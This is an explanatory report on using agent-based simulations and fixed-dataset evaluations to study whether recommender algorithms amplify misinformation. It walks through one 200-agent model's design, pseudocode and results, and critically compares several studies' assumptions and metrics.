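# Agent-based simulation as a method for studying how recommender systems spread misinformation

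## What is being simulated, and why simulate it?

Agent-based simulation is a way of studying how recommender systems, the algorithms that choose and order what each user sees on a platform, affect the spread of false content. A researcher writes a program with artificial users, an artificial network of who follows whom, and a recommendation algorithm, runs it over many time steps, and measures how far the false posts spread. The researcher can then replace only the algorithm and run the program again, a comparison that outsiders can almost never make on a real platform.

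### From writing a post to seeing it

Companies keep many details of their recommender systems (recommenders) private, but their general design is public. Two useful accounts are *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and the documentation that X (2026) released with the code of its "For You" feed.

When a user opens the app, the platform has too many posts to score them all without a delay. A fast, rough step called candidate selection therefore narrows them down, typically to a few hundred. On X, one component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches the rest of the platform for posts that resemble what the user has engaged with. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

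For each post that remains, a machine-learning model estimates how likely this user is to react to it. The estimate rests mainly on the record of past behaviour: how did similar people respond to similar posts? X's documentation lists fifteen predicted actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering over the post, blocking its author and reporting it. The system then combines the predictions into one number:

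score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Actions that the platform wants have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 2 for a repost and −50 for a report, a post with a 4% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a repost and a 0.01% chance of a report scores 0.04 + 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.055. A more provocative post, with chances of 3%, 2.5% and 0.02%, scores 0.03 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.07 and ranks higher, although users are less likely to like it and twice as likely to report it. The sum doesn't measure whether either post is true. A platform that wants accuracy to count has to add it separately, for instance by demoting posts that a classifier flags.

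After some adjustments, such as spreading out posts by the same author, the platform puts the highest-scoring posts at the top of the feed. Order matters because people stop scrolling. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok.

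The system records the reaction, or the lack of one, and uses it in later predictions. This feedback loop has its own section below. If the user reshares the post, it also becomes a candidate for that user's followers, some of whom may reshare it too. Long chains of reshares are rare. In one Twitter dataset that the essay cites, fewer than one tweet in 100,000 reached 1,000 retweets. A diffusion model is a rule for how an item passes from one user to the next through the network, and every simulation of spreading content contains one in some form.

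### Families of recommender

Commercial systems mix several techniques. Simulations tend to use purer versions, which make it easier to trace an effect to its cause:

- A popularity-based recommender shows everyone the items with the most engagement. It ignores individual taste, so a false story that has already collected many shares reaches people with no history of interest in the subject.
- User-based collaborative filtering compares people, and offers a user the things that others with a similar record have liked. It needs no information about what an item says.
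- Item-based collaborative filtering compares items by who engaged with them, and offers a user the neighbours of what that user already chose. This is the logic of "customers who bought this also bought that", familiar from online shops.
- A content-based recommender matches the subject of an item to the user's past interests. It can place a brand-new post that nobody has touched yet, which collaborative filtering cannot.
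- An engagement-ranking recommender predicts how likely the user is to react to each item and orders the items by a weighted score, as on X. Similarity between people and between posts goes into the prediction, so this family absorbs much of the others.

Simulation studies often use matrix factorisation, a variant of collaborative filtering. It infers a set of hidden attributes that together reproduce the record of who liked what, rather than comparing users or items directly. In a film catalogue, these attributes might be something like "funny" or "informative", though the algorithm does not name them.

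### What counts as misinformation

Misinformation here means false or misleading content, whatever the sharer's intent. Researchers need labels to count it, and they have two main ways to get them.

A source-level label marks a post by the reliability of the site it links to. One rating of a publisher covers every link to that publisher, so a researcher can label millions of posts with little effort. This method produces a known kind of error, because a correct football score from a disreputable site counts as misinformation and a false report in a respected newspaper does not. A post without a link gets no label.

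A claim-level label marks a post by whether what it says is true. *Simulations for novel problems in recommendation* (Bellogín and Deldjoo, 2021) describes a dataset of this kind that merged fact-checkers' findings with Twitter data. Claim-level labels come closer to what most people mean by misinformation, but they cover only the claims someone chose to check, and posts that repeat a false claim to rebut it need separate handling. Finding that a recommender favours unreliable publishers is therefore different from finding that it favours false claims, even when both are described as "misinformation".

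When the posts are artificial too, the modeller labels some of them false. This label affects the simulation only if the program handles false posts differently, for example by making users more likely to share them.

Exposure, engagement and belief are easy to confuse. Exposure is how often users see the content, and engagement is what they do about it. Engagement doesn't reliably show belief, because people may share content they doubt or not share content they believe. Amplification means exposure or consumption above a baseline, which must be stated for the term to have a fixed meaning. For example, the same feed may amplify misinformation relative to a chronological feed but reduce it relative to a popularity-based one.

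### Where the method came from

An agent-based model simulates many individual agents that follow set rules, and the overall outcome emerges from their interactions. In this field the agents are mostly simulated users, and the agent rule determines what each user reads, likes, shares or believes. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) illustrates the idea with a flock of starlings. No bird leads the flock and no simple set of variables describes it, but modellers in the 1980s found that simulated birds flock by themselves when each one responds to its neighbours.

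A small simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay shows why this matters for social media. A post spreads through a network whose users reshare what they see with a certain probability. A 10% cut in the chance that a user sees the post hardly changes its reach, but a 20% cut reduces its reach tenfold. These numbers apply only to that toy network, but nobody could infer the sudden drop from the rule for a single user.

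The oldest precursor of these simulations is the mathematics of epidemics. The textbook *Epidemic Modelling* (1999) traces rumour models in the probability literature to Anatol Rapoport and co-workers, from 1948 onwards. The standard version divides a population into people who have not heard the rumour, people who are spreading it, and people who know it but have stopped passing it on. The analogy with disease is imperfect, because patients recover without anyone's help, whereas in the standard model people stop spreading a rumour when they meet others who already know it. In *Epidemics and Rumours*, Daley and Kendall (1964) stressed that such models can assume different mechanisms of growth and decay, and that even the qualitative results may differ from what the comparison with epidemics suggests. Their caution still applies to diffusion models in general.

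Rumour models of this kind track the number of people in each group but don't represent individuals. The economist Thomas Schelling did model individuals in his work on segregation in the early 1970s, which Larooij and Törnberg treat as the start of agent-based modelling in social science. His simulated residents moved house if their preference about their neighbours wasn't met, and neighbourhoods became sharply segregated. A third tradition, opinion dynamics, gives each agent an opinion, often a number, and a rule for changing it after contact with others. Unlike epidemic models, it can represent a user who hears something and is more or less persuaded.

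Simulations of recommenders came later and were first used to study other problems, such as whether recommendations push everyone towards the same products. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 15 simulation studies of algorithmic systems. Seven dealt with recommenders, six with the diffusion of information and two with opinion dynamics. Only two of the 15 focused mainly on misinformation, and both were diffusion studies. This suggests that, as of 2021, the people simulating recommenders and the people simulating misinformation were largely working separately.

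The second group has grown since. *Comparing models of online misinformation distribution* (Liew, Tian and Li, 2024) covers 28 papers from the preceding decade and classes 43% of the models as agent-based and the rest as graph-based, meaning that users are nodes in a network. The boundary between the two classes is not sharp, since both of the misinformation studies that Lucherini and colleagues counted as agent-based appear to be classed as graph-based in the later survey. Only 14% of the 28 papers included any countermeasure against misinformation, and six had no check against real data.

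According to Larooij and Törnberg, agent-based modelling grew through the 1990s and early 2000s but stalled from about 2010, partly because critics found that modellers chose whatever rules seemed sensible to them. Agents driven by large language models have revived the field since 2023.

### Why not just look at the data?

Whether a recommender spread a false story depends on what would have happened to the story under a different recommender, and no record of that counterfactual exists. The direct way to find out is to run an experiment, but that requires access to a platform's users and algorithm. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) note in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* that platforms routinely run such experiments and restrict outsiders' access to the results.

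Outsiders can sometimes get a log of past behaviour, but it only records how people responded to what the old algorithm showed them. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. It biases tests that use the log towards recommenders that resemble the one that produced the data. For example, if a platform has always promoted popular posts, its log will be full of clicks on popular posts. A researcher who hides part of the log and tests which recommender best predicts the hidden part will then find that a popularity-based one does well.

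Testing a recommender once on such a fixed record is called static evaluation. Its advantages are that it uses real people's behavior and puts no one at risk. However, because no user responds, the researcher can see what the new algorithm would recommend but not what people would have done next.

Researchers can audit a platform's recommender without access to its algorithm by using automated accounts. They script the accounts' behaviour and record what the live platform serves them. These audits measure a scripted user's exposure to content from the real recommender, but not how a human audience would have reacted.

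Field experiments show real people different feeds and can establish cause and effect, but users influence each other. If half the users get a new feed and reshare less, the other half also see fewer reshares, so comparing the halves no longer isolates the effect of the feed. Pappalardo and colleagues regard this interference as a basic limit on controlled studies in social systems. It is a particular problem for research on misinformation, which spreads when users pass it on.

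Simulation gives researchers more control but loses contact with real behaviour. *Multiversal Simulacra* (Ekstrand, 2021) places the options on a scale that starts with static data. The second option is resampled data, where the behaviour is real but the researcher changes the mix. For example, Bellogín and Deldjoo dropped items from real users' profiles to create populations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of users shared some misinformation. The third is synthetic data from a statistical model, and the last is full simulation, in which artificial users respond to recommendations and the recommender retrains on their responses.

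In a fully synthetic simulation, the researcher knows things that no platform knows, such as what each user really prefers. Chaney and colleagues could therefore compare ordinary recommenders with an "ideal" one that ranks items by their true value to each user.

Lucherini and colleagues consider agent-based models especially good at revealing unintended effects, because nobody writes the outcome into the program. Pappalardo and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that heavy assumptions limit how much a simulation can reveal of the unexpected. Both seem right, but about different kinds of surprise. A simulation can show familiar rules combining in a way nobody foresaw, but it cannot reveal a human habit that the rules leave out.

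### Three uses of a simulation

Much disagreement about these models arises because people judge a model built for one purpose by the standards of another. The models serve at least three distinct purposes.

The most modest purpose is to show that a mechanism is possible. The usual example is Schelling's model of segregation, which bears little resemblance to a real city. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) argue in *Simulation as Experiment* that the model is powerful because it is so simple, with a single preference being enough to produce segregation. Realistic detail would only have obscured the cause. But a sufficient cause need not be the actual one, and the model doesn't show how much of the segregation in any real city came from mild preferences and how much from discriminatory lending or law. Similarly, a simulation in which a recommender spreads falsehoods by rewarding engagement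 shows that this could happen, but not whether it happened on Facebook.

A second use is comparing recommender designs by simulating each with the same users and network to see which lets less misinformation through. The absolute numbers may be wrong as long as the ranking is right. This use is more demanding because the ranking has to hold under reasonable changes in the assumptions. Ekstrand recommends rerunning the simulation across a range of plausible assumptions and treating a result as highly tentative if modest changes overturn it.

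A small change in measurement can alter how a simulation ranks recommenders. Winecoff and colleagues found this when they rebuilt a simulation by Chaney and colleagues, which tests whether recommenders make users behave more alike than an ideal recommender would. The simulation measures how much each user's choices overlap with those of the most similar other user. The original study identified that user from the algorithm's own estimates of users' tastes, which change at each retraining. The replicators at first used the users' true tastes, an equally reasonable interpretation that changed one line of code among hundreds. Every recommender homogenised behaviour more than the ideal one under the original measure, but matrix factorisation and content-based recommendation homogenised it less when similarity was based on true tastes. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender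 Systems?* (2020), which relies heavily on simulated users, also cautions that a design that performs best in simulation is not guaranteed to do so on a platform.

The most demanding use of simulation is forecasting the size of an effect, such as how much less misinformation people would see if a platform made a particular change. Researchers must first calibrate the model by setting its parameters so that its output matches chosen features of real data, then validate it by checking it against evidence they didn't use for calibration. Calibration alone proves little when a model has many adjustable parameters. Larooij and Törnberg recall John von Neumann's joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with a fifth.

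A well-calibrated model can inform real decisions. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay to test a proposed dam, and calibrated it carefully with measurements from the bay. Winecoff and colleagues recount that the model indicated the dam would not improve the water supply and would do disastrous ecological damage. The engineers could measure the flows they were imitating and reproduce them with real water, but a researcher simulating a social platform has to write down a rule for how a person decides to pass on a rumour.

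## How does such a simulation work, step by step?

*Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model with all the usual parts. The model simulates 200 users of a social network over 600 time steps. The researchers ran it with five different recommenders and compared how much misinformation the users saw and engaged with.

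### The agents and their network

Of the 200 agents, 180 are regular users, 14 are bots and 6 are influencers. At each step, an agent's chance of being active averages 0.3 for regular users, 0.5 for influencers and 0.7 for bots. Naivety is high for bots and moderate for everyone else. Bots post misinformation often, while influencers rarely do. The published description gives no numbers for these last two traits, only words such as "high" and "moderate".

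Each agent has a preference vector, a list of numbers that describes its tastes, and each post has a topic vector of the same kind. The model compares them by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. With two topics, health and football, an agent who cares only about health has the vector (1, 0). A post that is equally about both has the vector (1, 1), and its similarity to the agent's vector is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A post only about health would score 1, and one only about football would score 0.

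Agents are more likely to follow others with similar preferences, so like-minded users form clusters in the network. The average agent has six followers, and influencers have about 20 times as many followers as regular users. If the average covers all 200 agents, a regular user has about four followers and an influencer about 80, or 40% of the population. The network and the preferences stay fixed for the whole run.

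Each agent is in one of three states adapted from epidemic models. Agents start as susceptible. An agent becomes exposed when a false post appears in its feed, and infected when it engages with one. After 40 steps, an infected agent can return to being susceptible or exposed, depending on whether its feed still contains misinformation. The model does not represent what agents believe, so "infected" means only that an agent recently engaged with a false post.

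### Posts and the decision to share

A run starts with 400 posts, 10% of them false, and the agents add more as it goes on. Each post has an engagement score that starts at 1.0 for a real post and 1.5 for a false one, and decays exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per step. A post that no agent engages with loses half its score in about seven steps and 98% of it in 40. The original posts therefore fade early unless agents keep engaging with them, and most of the 600-step run depends on what the agents post later. How often the bots post misinformation probably matters more than the initial 10%, but it is one of the traits described only as "high".

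The idea of decaying engagement comes from *Realistic Aspects of Simulation Models for Fake News Epidemics over Social Networks* (Lotito, Zanella and Casari, 2021), which used a much slower decay. Its false story still has 14% of its initial engagement at the end of the simulation, while an untouched post in the newer model falls to that level after 20 of the 600 steps.

When an active agent considers a post, the model calculates

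appeal = similarity to the agent's preferences × agent's credibility × post's engagement

with a cap of 1.5, which presumably applies to the engagement term. For an agent with a credibility of 0.5 and a post with a similarity of 0.8, a new real post has an appeal of 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.40. A new false post on the same topic has an appeal of 0.60.

Jakobsen and colleagues describe this rule in three different ways. Their list of model components includes the agent's credibility, but the accompanying text replaces it with naivety. In their discussion of limitations, they write that engagement depends only on whether topic similarity passes a threshold. A reader would need the code to know which version produced the results.

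### The five recommenders

The popularity-based recommender ranks posts by recent engagement. The content-based one ranks them by the cosine similarity between a post's topic and a user's preferences, which the sharing rule also uses. A random recommender is the baseline. The other two use user-based and item-based collaborative filtering.

A label such as "user-based" does not fully specify how a recommender scores posts. Fernández, Bellogín and Cantador (2021), in *Analysing the Effect of Recommendation Algorithms on the Amplification of Misinformation*, score a post for a user by finding the k most similar users and adding up the similarities of those who shared it, each raised to a power q. If two of these users, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.5, shared post A and another, with a similarity of 0.9, shared post B, then A scores higher when q = 1 (1.1 to 0.9), but B scores higher when q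 = 3 (0.73 to 0.34). The newer study does not report its values of k and q.

### One time step

Jakobsen and colleagues describe the ingredients of a step but not their exact order, so the order here is a reconstruction.

```
for each step t = 1, 2, ..., 600:

    reduce every post's engagement by the factor e^(-0.1)

    for each agent a:
        feed = posts shared by the accounts that a follows
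               + 10 posts that the recommender picks for a

        if a is susceptible and the feed contains a false post:
            a becomes exposed

        with probability activity(a):
            for each post p in the feed:
                appeal = similarity(a, p) * credibility(a)
                         * min(engagement(p), 1.5)
                if appeal is high enough:
                    a shares p with its followers
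                    raise engagement(p)
                    add (a, p) to the record of who engaged with what
                    if p is false: a becomes infected
            a may write a new post, true or false

        if a is infected but has not engaged with a false post
        for 40 steps:
            a becomes exposed if its feed contains a false post,
            and susceptible if not

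    update the recommender from the record
    save the infection rate and the misinformation measures
```

The line that updates the recommender closes the feedback loop. To compare recommenders, the researcher changes only the line that picks the 10 posts.

A step has no fixed length in real time. If a step is an hour, a run lasts 25 days and an infection wears off in less than two days.

### Three measures, two of them with rival definitions

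The infection rate is the number of infected agents divided by the total number of agents. The total includes the 14 bots, which exist to share misinformation, so they may account for up to 0.07 of every infection rate. Lotito and colleagues avoided this by counting only ordinary users.

The misinformation ratio difference shows whether a recommender serves more misinformation than some baseline. Fernández and colleagues introduced it as the share of misinformation in a user's past behaviour minus the share in that user's recommendations, averaged over all users. Pathak, Spezzano and Pera (2023), in *Understanding the Contribution of Recommendation Algorithms on Misinformation Recommendation and Misinformation Dissemination*, write the same definition as a formula:

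MRD = (1/T) Σ (M_train − M_rec)

where T is the number of users, M_train is the share of misinformation in the data about a user that the recommender learned from, and M_rec is the share in the user's recommendations. A positive value means that the recommender serves less misinformation than the user's history contains.

Jakobsen and colleagues reversed the sign and changed the baseline. Their version is the share of misinformation in recommendations minus the share in all content, so a positive value means over-recommendation. For a user whose history is 20% misinformation and whose ten recommendations include three false posts, on a platform where 10% of content is false, the original definition gives 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and the newer one gives 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2. Figures from the two kinds of study therefore can't be compared just by flipping the sign. In the rest of this report, positive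 values mean over-recommendation.

The misinformation count has a similar problem. In both earlier studies it is the proportion of a user's recommendations that are misinformation, so it lies between 0 and 1, whereas in the simulation it is the average number of misinformation items recommended to each user.

### What the model produced

These are averages over the whole run:

| Recommender | Infection rate | Misinformation ratio difference | Misinformation count |
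|---|---|---|---|
| Content-based | 0.263 | −0.012 | 11.078 |
| Item-based | 0.267 | −0.018 | 10.599 |
| User-based | 0.398 | +0.007 | 11.959 |
| Random | 0.405 | +0.002 | 11.985 |
| Popularity-based | 0.476 | +0.058 | 13.640 |

The popularity-based recommender did worst on all three measures. User-based filtering performed almost the same as random choice, while item-based and content-based recommendation did clearly better on infections. The item-based result contradicts earlier tests on fixed datasets, a conflict discussed in a later section.

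The unit of these counts is unclear, but percentages fit better than counts per step or totals for the run. The ten recommendations in a step cannot include 12 false posts, and 10% of the 6,000 recommendations each user gets in a run would be 600. If 11.985 means that 12.0% of random recommendations were false, subtracting the ratio difference of 0.2 points implies that 11.8% of the platform's content is false. The same calculation gives a plausible 11% to 12.5% for the user-based, item-based and content-based recommenders, but under 8% for the popularity-based one.

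Compared with random choice, the content-based recommender cut the misinformation count by about 8% but cut infections by 35%. Part of the explanation may be that an agent counts as infected only once, whether it engages with one false post or ten. A recommender that sends false posts about health mainly to agents interested in health would therefore infect fewer agents than one that scatters the same number of posts at random. If so, some of the apparent protection comes from concentrating the misinformation on fewer people.

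The infection rate depends heavily on how long infections last, which is set here to 40 steps. As a rough guide, suppose all agents have the same chance q of engaging with a false post at each step. The infected share then settles at 1 − (1 − q)^40. An infection rate of 0.476 corresponds to a q of about 1.6%, and 0.263 to about 0.8%. If infections wore off after 10 steps instead, the same behaviour would produce rates of about 0.15 and 0.07. The popularity-based recommender would still do worse, but it would infect about 15% of the population instead of nearly half.

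### What follows from the head start

False posts start with 50% more engagement than real ones. If nobody engages with either, a false post stays ahead of a brand-new real one for as long as

1.5 × e^(−0.1t) > 1, that is, t < ln(1.5)/0.1 ≈ 4 steps.

Compared with an untouched real post of the same age, it stays 50% ahead for good.

This advantage raises false posts in the popularity ranking, and it also makes agents more willing to share them under any recommender. The popularity-based recommender's poor result is therefore close to an assumption of the model. Jakobsen and colleagues write that they expected it because of how the algorithm works and because they had made misinformation more engaging. They cite a review of psychological research for the claim that misinformation is more engaging, but they don't derive the figure of 1.5 from it.

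They also point to spikes in the popularity-based recommender's ratio difference, which they consider a realistic picture of misinformation going viral for short periods. Much of this may be arithmetic, because a popularity-based recommender gives nearly everyone the same ten posts. One more false post in the top ten therefore raises the misinformation share for the whole platform by about ten percentage points at once. For the other recommenders, the share is an average over 200 different lists, so it would look smoother even if individual false posts went viral just as often.

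The head start that false posts get from extra sharing does not explain the good results for content-based and item-based recommendation. The content-based recommender does not use engagement data. The item-based one learns from what agents engage with, so the extra sharing should, if anything, make it recommend more false posts.

Other assumptions could still be responsible. Agents in this model post about what they like, and the bots write a disproportionate share of the false posts. If these cluster around the tastes of 14 bots, a content-based recommender will show them mostly to agents who share those tastes. It would then under-recommend misinformation without any information about which posts are true, and would lose this advantage on a platform where people write false posts about everything. A modeller could test this by giving the false posts random topics. Rerunning the model with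 every post starting at 1.0 would show how much of the popularity result depends on the head start. The published results include neither test.

Two newer simulations give false or poor content no built-in advantage. In one, *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 agents pick posts from their feeds at random, so no post was more attractive than another. When the recommender ranked posts from the whole platform by popularity, a small set of posts still got most of the exposure, and early engagement predicted later exposure almost perfectly. With user-based collaborative filtering, early engagement did not predict later exposure at all. Popularity ranking thus makes some posts popular by pure chance, but because the simulated posts are neither true nor false, the result gives no reason to expect the popular ones to be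 false.

Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026), in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, gave each message a quality between −1 and +1. Their agents reshare a message only if its quality exceeds a personal threshold, which gives good content an advantage. Switching from a chronological feed to popularity ranking slightly improved the average quality of what agents saw on two simulated networks, from 0.409 to 0.481 on one resembling Facebook and from 0.423 to 0.482 on one resembling Twitter. On a platform where every agent could reach every other, which they compare to TikTok, the same switch lowered average quality from 0.382 to 0.032. The messages that came to dominate that platform had appeared early and were not especially bad.

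The three models suggest that popularity ranking magnifies an early lead, whatever its source. False posts get that lead in the first model, lucky posts in the second, and good or early posts in the third. The claim that popularity-based recommenders favour misinformation therefore needs evidence that real misinformation tends to get ahead early, and a simulation that assumes this cannot provide that evidence.

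### How much weight the numbers can bear

Jakobsen and colleagues ran each recommender five times and reported averages without intervals or any other measure of spread, so some of the smaller differences could be noise. The infection rates for content-based and item-based recommendation differ by 0.004, or less than one agent in a population of 200. Those for user-based and random recommendation differ by 0.007, or between one and two agents. They report this second difference as a 0.07% improvement, but their figures imply 0.7 percentage points. The gap between popularity-based and content-based recommendation is about 43 agents and is much less likely to be noise.

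Using a small number of runs is also riskiest under popularity ranking. On Saeed and colleagues' fully connected platform, ten runs with identical settings produced average qualities from −0.243 to +0.439 under popularity ranking, a spread of 0.682, compared with 0.083 under a chronological feed. Averaging over five runs would narrow the larger spread by a factor of only about 2.2 (the square root of five), leaving it well above the chronological figure. By comparison, Lotito and colleagues ran 400 simulations per scenario.

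The parameters are another weak point. Jakobsen and colleagues found little research on typical follower numbers or on how much online content is misinformation, and set the values from their own perception of social media. They didn't calibrate the model against real data, which they leave for future work. They also don't report varying the values to see whether the ranking of recommenders holds, which would have been possible without real data.

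The paper lists other limitations. Agents follow fixed rules and never learn, users' interests don't change, and nobody unfollows anyone. The model leaves out breaking news, and whether an agent engages with a post doesn't depend on the post's emotional appeal, its presentation or the credibility of its source. The model also tests each recommender separately, although real platforms combine them.

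They argue that the model gives at least some realistic insight because its results are plausible and explainable, resemble what happens on real platforms, and mostly agree with earlier studies. But agreement about popularity-based recommenders is weak evidence when the head start all but guarantees it, and plausible explanations are easy to find afterwards. For instance, they suggest that user-based filtering does badly because it groups naive users together, but they report no measurement of such groups. Their better argument is that the model is a flexible way to try out interventions and to watch a recommender change as it learns from its users. The simulation also led to a surprising claim about item-based filtering that other researchers can test.

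### The choices every modeller makes

Every such simulation needs a network, content, an agent rule, a recommender, a schedule and an outcome measure. The table compares the choices above with those in *If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026), which describes a larger simulator built around Italian Twitter data on COVID-19 vaccines.

| | Jakobsen and colleagues | Morini and colleagues | Saeed and colleagues | Verdolotti and colleagues |
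|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 200 agents, links favour similar tastes | 1,000 agents, a few with very many links | Four structures, from a tree to all-to-all | 50,000 or 90,000 agents, each following three others on average |
| Content | True or false; false starts ahead | No truth or quality | Quality from −1 to +1 | Quality score fitted to ratings of news sites |
| Agent rule | Taste × credibility × engagement | Random choice from the feed | Share if quality passes a personal threshold | Users with extreme tastes in quality reshare similar content |
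| Recommender | Five, tested separately | Six, one of them a mixture | Chronological or popularity-based | Mix of followed accounts and trending posts |
| Schedule | 600 steps | 720 hourly rounds | 10,000 steps, one agent active in each | 306 simulated days |
| Outcome | Infections and misinformation recommended | How exposure is distributed | Reach, exposure, engagement and quality | Share of low-quality content |

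Several of these choices can change what a simulation finds, as well as the size of the effect. Saeed and colleagues found that on a tree-like platform resembling Reddit, replacing a chronological feed with popularity ranking had no detectable effect, because the platform's structure already limited which content could reach which users. In simulations by Morini and colleagues, ranking all posts by popularity favoured a few posts, largely regardless of who wrote them. Ranking mainly posts from accounts that the user follows spread exposure over more posts but shifted it towards authors who were already well connected.

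Modelers can also give misinformation an advantage in different ways. Verdolotti and colleagues made the appeal of low-quality posts more variable, so most do no better than other posts and a few go viral. This is quite different from starting every false post 50% ahead. The extremes matter most in a popularity-based feed, because it shows only the top few posts.

The schedule determines which timing effects a model can represent. In the model by Verdolotti and colleagues, agents act in sequence and cannot react to a post immediately. The median delay before a post's first reshare was 4.9 hours in the simulation and 0.1 hours in the real data. This gap matters little for a study of daily totals, but it would make the model unsuitable for studying a rumour's first hour. Lotito and colleagues let each agent log on at its own random times, so a post can remain unread while its engagement decays.

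The choice of outcome measure can reverse a finding. When Saeed and colleagues switched their fully connected platform to popularity ranking, the average number of feeds a message appeared in fell by 99%, but the average number of agents who looked at it rose sixfold.

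## Which recommenders favour misinformation when tested on fixed datasets?

In a static evaluation, researchers train several recommenders on a record of what real people shared, rather than on simulated users, and count the false items that each would show to each user. They don't have to assume how appealing false posts are, because the data already reflect that appeal. The results still depend on how the researchers assembled the record and what they count.

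### COVID-19 claims on Twitter

Fernández, Bellogín and Cantador knew of no earlier test of this kind when they released *Analysing the Effect of Recommendation Algorithms on the Amplification of Misinformation* in 2021. The Open University's Knowledge Media Institute (KMi, 2024) reports that Fernández presented a later version at the Web Science conference in 2024.

The researchers found no public dataset that recorded both who shared what and which items were false, so they built one. They merged four collections of fact-checked claims into a list of 59,525 false claims. They then took 476 tweets that fact-checkers had labelled false, sampled the people who wrote or retweeted them (at most 20 retweeters per tweet), and downloaded up to 3,200 tweets from each person. After filtering, they had 2,921 users, 1,014,004 items and 1,116,658 shares. Every user had shared between 1 and 15 false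 items, so the data leave out people who never share misinformation and those who share it most often.

False items made up about 3% of the average user's record. To study platforms with more misinformation, the researchers made three versions of the dataset by deleting items from each record until false ones reached 20%, 50% or 80%. These percentages are shares of each user's record, although Bellogín and Deldjoo later described them as the proportion of users who shared any misinformation.

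The table shows what percentage of the top ten recommendations were false:

| Recommender | Unaltered data | Target 20% | Target 50% | Target 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 75.7 |
| Popularity-based | 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Matrix factorisation | 4.0 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| User-based | 5.4 | 21.3 | 23.5 | 76.6 |
| Item-based | 1.3 | 6.3 | 11.2 | 62.7 |

The popularity-based recommender goes from recommending almost no misinformation to recommending only misinformation, mostly because of how the data were made. In the unaltered record, the average item has only 1.1 sharers. False items tend to have more, partly because the researchers recruited users who had shared the same false tweets. To reach the 20% target, the researchers deleted 97% of all shares, nearly all of them shares of items other than the false ones. Most of the remaining items with several sharers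 were false. Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that the reason for the result may be obvious, but consider the situation realistic because a few false stories often become popular quickly.

Even in the unaltered data, false items were close to the top of the popularity ranking. When the researchers lengthened the popularity-based list from ten items to twenty, the share of false items rose from 0.2% to 9.8%, or about two items in twenty. A platform that used the longer list would have shown those two items to nearly everyone.

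Matrix factorisation gave a more consistent result, with a larger share of misinformation in its top ten than in users' own records in all four versions of the data. On the unaltered data, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points, while user-based filtering exceeded users' records by 2.2 points and item-based filtering fell 2.0 points below them. All three methods recommended more misinformation than random choice did. Item-based filtering therefore amplified misinformation on this dataset relative to random recommendations, but not relative to what users had already shared.

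The most altered version deserves little weight because it contains only 3,909 shares by 1,999 users, about two each, which gives collaborative filtering almost nothing to learn from. The published differences also imply that false items made up 98.5% of the average record in this version rather than 80%, and about 14% rather than 20% in the least altered one. Rounding on very short records is a likely cause.

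A recommender's settings can matter as much as its family. Fernández and colleagues varied the number of similar users, or neighbours, on which user-based filtering relies. In the 20% version, the false share was 24.2% with 100 neighbours and 4.8% with ten, in figures that pool several other settings. Item-based filtering stayed between 12.1% and 13.6% in the same comparison, so it recommended less misinformation than user-based filtering when neighbourhoods were large, but more when they were small. User-based filtering probably does worse with many neighbours because its recommendations then reflect the preferences of the whole population, and so favour whatever is popular.

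The researchers did not measure whether users would have wanted any of these recommendations. They trained the recommenders on the whole record, which left no held-out shares to predict. Recommending at random looks excellent on the unaltered data, but a platform could not use it.

### Counting fakes in top-ten lists

Pathak and colleagues added the missing test of accuracy, then simulated what happens after people receive the recommendations. For the simulation, they needed to know who followed whom. They found only two public datasets with enough data on both sharing and following.

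| | PolitiFact | HealthStory |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,028 | 5,406 |
| News items | 542 | 1,690 |
| Fake items | 322 | 472 |
| Shares | 20,265 | 120,124 |
| Shares of fake items | 56% | 25% |
| Follow links among users | 3,021 | 4,102 |

The PolitiFact items carry verdicts from the fact-checking site of that name. The test in HealthStory is looser, and a health news story counts as fake if it scored below 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers kept only people who had shared at least eight of the items, so that the recommenders had enough data to learn from. This reduced the PolitiFact data from 295,469 users to 1,028, so the results describe unusually active sharers. The filter also left sparse networks, and HealthStory has fewer follow links than users.

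They tested seven recommenders: popularity-based, random, content-based, user-based, item-based, matrix factorisation, and a "trust-based" form of matrix factorisation that pulls the estimate of each user's tastes towards those of the accounts the user follows. In the first experiment, they hid the last item each user had shared, trained the recommenders on the rest, and produced a top-ten list for each user. They measured accuracy by how high the hidden item ranked and counted the fake items on each list.

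In both datasets, user-based filtering, item-based filtering and ordinary matrix factorisation recommended significantly more fakes than the popularity-based, content-based and trust-based recommenders did. The first three recommended about the same proportion of fakes as appeared in users' own records, so they reproduced existing habits without amplifying them much. The content-based and trust-based recommenders listed a smaller proportion of fakes than users had shared.

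Collaborative filtering was also the most accurate family, which Pathak and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between satisfying users and limiting misinformation. Part of that trade-off comes from defining accuracy as predicting what people will share. Most shares in the PolitiFact data are of fakes, so the hidden item is often a fake, and a recommender scores well by recommending it.

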